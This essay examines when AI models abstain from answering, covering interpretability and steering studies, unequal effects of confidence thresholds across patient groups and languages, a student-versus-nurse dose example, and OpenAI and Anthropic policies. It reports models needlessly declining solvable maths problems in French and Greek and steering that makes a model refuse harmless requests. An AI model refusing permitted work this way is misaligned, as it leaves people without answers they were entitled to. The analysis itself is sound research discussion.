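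Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. Just before replying, a model scores every possible next token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that starts an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other token. A positive difference favours answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

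This difference is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers looked for the components that matter to the decision. They attached an adjustable dial to each one and trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, adding pressure first to turn every dial up and then to turn them all down. The important components were those whose dials resisted the pressure, and they made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

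This account is probably too simple. A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favour answering almost eliminated needless abstentions, but a 1,000-fold increase in the output of those that favour abstaining barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. If the signals for abstaining were merely too weak, amplifying them should have helped. The practical result is more convincing. A small classifier that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Like Liu and colleagues' probe, it lets a program outside the model use information that the model contains but doesn't act on.

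Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal activity directly. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. They averaged the difference in Qwen3-4B's activity between the two questions across 64 such pairs to get a direction associated with abstaining. Adding this direction to the activity in the model's middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented items, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. They found similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests.

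Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, so this is a crude way to make a model careful. The three directions overlap, and adding one changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons. A developer who used this method to stop an assistant from guessing at obscure facts might also make it refuse harmless requests.

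## Who bears the cost of declined answers, and who should set the threshold?

When an assistant becomes more cautious, some people lose answers and others avoid errors. In the invented mix of 1,000 prompts, if the assistant declines every question about an obscure fact, the people asking those questions lose 30 right answers and avoid 70 wrong ones. Programmers still get all their answers, a fifth of which are wrong. Whether declining helps the first group depends on how much an error matters to them. If an error is four times as bad as no answer, declining cuts their losses from 280 units to 100, counting each missing answer as one unit. If they can check a name quickly, so that an error is only 1.1 times as bad, declining raises their losses from 77 units to 100.

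### Groups that gain less from caution

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) found that a threshold can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

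The table shows how this could happen, with invented numbers.

| Patients | Answers with no threshold | Right | Answers above the threshold | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 600 | 588 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 650 | 613 (94%) |

Average accuracy rises by seven points, but the gap between patients with and without tubes grows from 30 points to 48. The model can be wrong with high confidence when there is no tube, so the threshold does not withhold those errors. If the model had withheld right and wrong answers at the same rates in both groups, patients without tubes would have received about 42 right answers and 11 wrong ones, an accuracy of 79%.

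Jones and colleagues made the same comparison on five real datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. The worst-off group did substantially worse than it would have under such an even split. In one dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only half of these questions, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model declined more. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

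Jones and colleagues base their explanation on the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the system shows only right answers with margins of at least 1 and wrong answers with margins of −1 or below. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold then raises accuracy on the answers shown from 90% to 98% in a strong group and from 60% to 68% in a weaker one, but lowers it from 40% to 32% in a group where the model is usually wrong. They prove that for symmetric curves that meet a condition on their shape, accuracy before any abstention determines whether a threshold helps or hurts.

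A language model answering open questions may not fit this pattern. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly, yet its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Jones and colleagues also chose datasets where models were already known to rely on misleading cues, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

Researchers had some success training models to be about equally accurate on every group, after which abstention improved accuracy for all of them. This training requires group labels. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates without retraining, but the group on which the model is less accurate then gets fewer answers.

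### Declining in French and Greek

Some of the evidence on unequal effects in language models comes from comparing languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, models had to decline many more questions in Tamil than in English to reach the same accuracy in both languages. A Tamil speaker therefore has to accept either more errors or fewer answers.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) studied whether models recognise mathematics problems that have no solution. They translated 313 solvable problems into French and Greek, along with 1,102 unsolvable versions that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. They tested Gemma 4 31B, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B in English, French and Greek. They also tested two Llama models that other developers had adapted to a single language, French-Alpaca in French and English and Llama-Krikri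 in Greek and English. They used two prompts, one that only requested a solution and one that warned the problem might be unsolvable and allowed that as an answer.

With the ordinary prompt, only the two Qwen models declined at a substantial rate, around 25%. The warning made every model decline much more. French-Alpaca then declined most in French and Krikri most in Greek. In those languages, both rejected more unsolvable problems and many more solvable ones.

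Adaptation therefore seems to have made these models decline more often in their target language without making them much better at declining the right problems. A probe of Krikri's internal activity separated solvable from unsolvable problems less well in Greek than in English, with an AUROC 7.9 points lower, so better recognition of flawed problems is unlikely to explain the extra abstentions in Greek.

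It is less clear how much harm these needless abstentions did. With the ordinary prompt, Krikri solved only 14.7% of the solvable problems in Greek, and French-Alpaca solved 7.4% in French, so most of the answers they withheld would probably have been wrong. But the models could decline only by calling the problem unsolvable, which is a wrong answer when a solution exists. A student who believed it would give up on a solvable problem, whereas "I don't know" might have led them to ask a teacher.

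The models with broader language training also had uneven results. With the warning, Gemma and the Qwen models caught unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages but rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. But with the ordinary prompt, both Qwen models did better in Greek than in English on both kinds of problem. A developer therefore has to test the assistant in each language with the prompt it will use, because caution doesn't always work worse in a less common language.

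### The same question from a student and a nurse

Even if a model were equally accurate for everyone, people would need different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The harm can also differ between two people who ask the same question.

Suppose a student revising for an exam and a nurse checking a prescription both ask for the maximum daily dose of a drug for an 18 kg child. For the student, a wrong answer might be twice as bad as no answer. The nurse can look up the dose in a minute, but an error could poison the child, so a wrong answer might be 100 times as bad as none. By Chow's rule, the confidence thresholds for answering are 50% for the student and 99% for the nurse. If the model's confidence is 90%, it should answer the student and decline to answer the nurse.

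Now suppose 900 students and 100 nurses ask such questions, and the assistant can't tell them apart. On average, an error is then 11.8 times as bad as a declined answer, so the best single threshold is 91.5%. The table shows the expected losses at two levels of confidence, counting each declined answer as one unit.

| Confidence and policy | Students' loss | Nurses' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
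| 90% sure, answer everyone | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| 90% sure, decline everyone | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% sure, answer only students | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| 95% sure, answer everyone | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| 95% sure, decline everyone | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 95% sure, answer only students | 90 | 100 | 190 |

With the single threshold, the assistant declines everyone when it is 90% sure, and the students lose 720 units more than necessary. When it is 95% sure, it answers everyone, and the nurses lose 400 units more than necessary. At any confidence between 50% and 99%, a single policy is wrong for one of the two groups.

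### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). The model should express more doubt when it is less sure and when an error would do more harm. If it isn't confident enough, it should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the changes include clearer guidance on false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

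Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's ranking "vague", and very different policies can satisfy it. The two sets of values below are invented, and both satisfy the ranking.

| Outcome or policy | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −10 |
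| Best policy: decline below | 38% | 86% |
| Best policy: answer without a hedge above | 71% | 96% |

A model that is 80% sure should answer plainly in the first case and decline in the second. OpenAI asks the model to consider the stakes, but the model has to infer what they are.

In one *Model Spec* example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to ask for the drug's name. Guessing ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" both break the rules. For a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI treats both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution as violations. Admitting failure after several attempts is only a minor issue, as is giving a flawed solution that mentions a doubtful assumption. These examples fit the fifth view, that an assistant should decline only as a last resort.

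OpenAI also wants models to express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This makes conversation more natural, but "I think" could mean 60% or 95%. That difference may not matter to the student, but the nurse can't apply a 99% threshold without a number.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) emphasizes character and judgement. It says the company wants its model Claude to be honest and exceptionally helpful. It includes calibration in honesty and treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty. These principles count against both bluffing and needless abstention, but they don't settle how many declined answers are acceptable to avoid one error.

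### Who should choose?

The company that develops the model has to choose a default threshold, because most users will never state one. It is also well placed to check how often answers with a given confidence score are right. However, its interests differ from its users'. Accuracy leaderboards reward it for guessing, but it can also gain from too much caution. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and one poisoned child would probably damage its reputation more than thousands of unanswered revision questions.

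A change to the default also affects everyone at once. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give more accurate answers with fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. The change may have helped most people, but the student and the nurse would have received the same update.

A business that deploys the assistant, such as a hospital with a tool for checking doses, often knows much more than its developer about how people will use it. OpenAI lets businesses override its default advice on uncertainty, and their instructions take priority over a user's. OpenAI expects overly restrictive businesses to lose customers. Competition probably discourages needless abstention, because users notice when an assistant declines, but it is a weaker defence against errors, which users often don't notice.

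The business may also pay little for wrong answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds. Passing a customer to an employee costs the shop $5, while a wrong answer costs the shop $4 in complaints and the customer $50. The shop saves money if the chatbot always answers, even when it is almost certainly wrong. If the shop also counted the customer's loss, the chatbot would need to be about 91% likely to be right before answering was worthwhile.

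Users know why they are asking, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons of principle to let them choose the threshold. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends its system of instructions partly by appealing to human autonomy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

Letting users choose the threshold can help even if many never change it. In the dose example, suppose the model is 90% sure and the default threshold is 50%. If half the nurses raise it to 99%, the total loss is 730 units, compared with 1,000 under the best single threshold. If the default is 99% and half the students lower it to 50%, the loss is 640. The 99% default is also safer, because no nurse receives a wrong dose unless she lowers the threshold herself, whereas about five do under the 50% default. For film titles,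 a lower default would make more sense.

Few people could say whether they want a threshold of 90% or 99%, so offering users a choice between "studying" and "checking something before I act" would probably work better than asking for a number. A program outside the model should apply the matching threshold, since models often fail to follow one stated in the prompt. Some users will still choose badly. For example, a person who selects "studying" when asking about a drug dose may later give that dose to a sick relative.

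Users may also choose a threshold that suits them but harms someone else. A nurse who lowers the threshold saves a minute each time, but her patient bears most of the risk. If she treats an error as only five times as bad as the delay, her threshold falls to 80%, and she will accept the answer that is 90% likely to be right.

The best argument for a regulator in fields such as medicine is that the patient chose neither the assistant nor its settings. A rule requiring 95% confidence would be easy to evade, because a developer could use a confidence score that is always too high. A better rule would limit the measured error rate among the answers given, separately for each language and major group of patients.

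A company could still meet that limit by declining most questions from a group its model serves badly. The regulator could also require a minimum answer rate, but the two rules may be impossible to satisfy together. To answer 90% of questions with at most 5% of those answers wrong, a model needs a base error rate of 14.5% or less, even if it chooses perfectly which questions to decline. A model that gets 30% of Greek questions wrong has to decline at least 26% of them to meet the 5% limit. The company would then have to improve the model or withdraw it from Greek-speaking hospitals. Requiring companies to publish their answer rates in each language may be a better rule, because a hospital in Athens could then decide whether an assistant that declines a quarter of its questions is still worth having.
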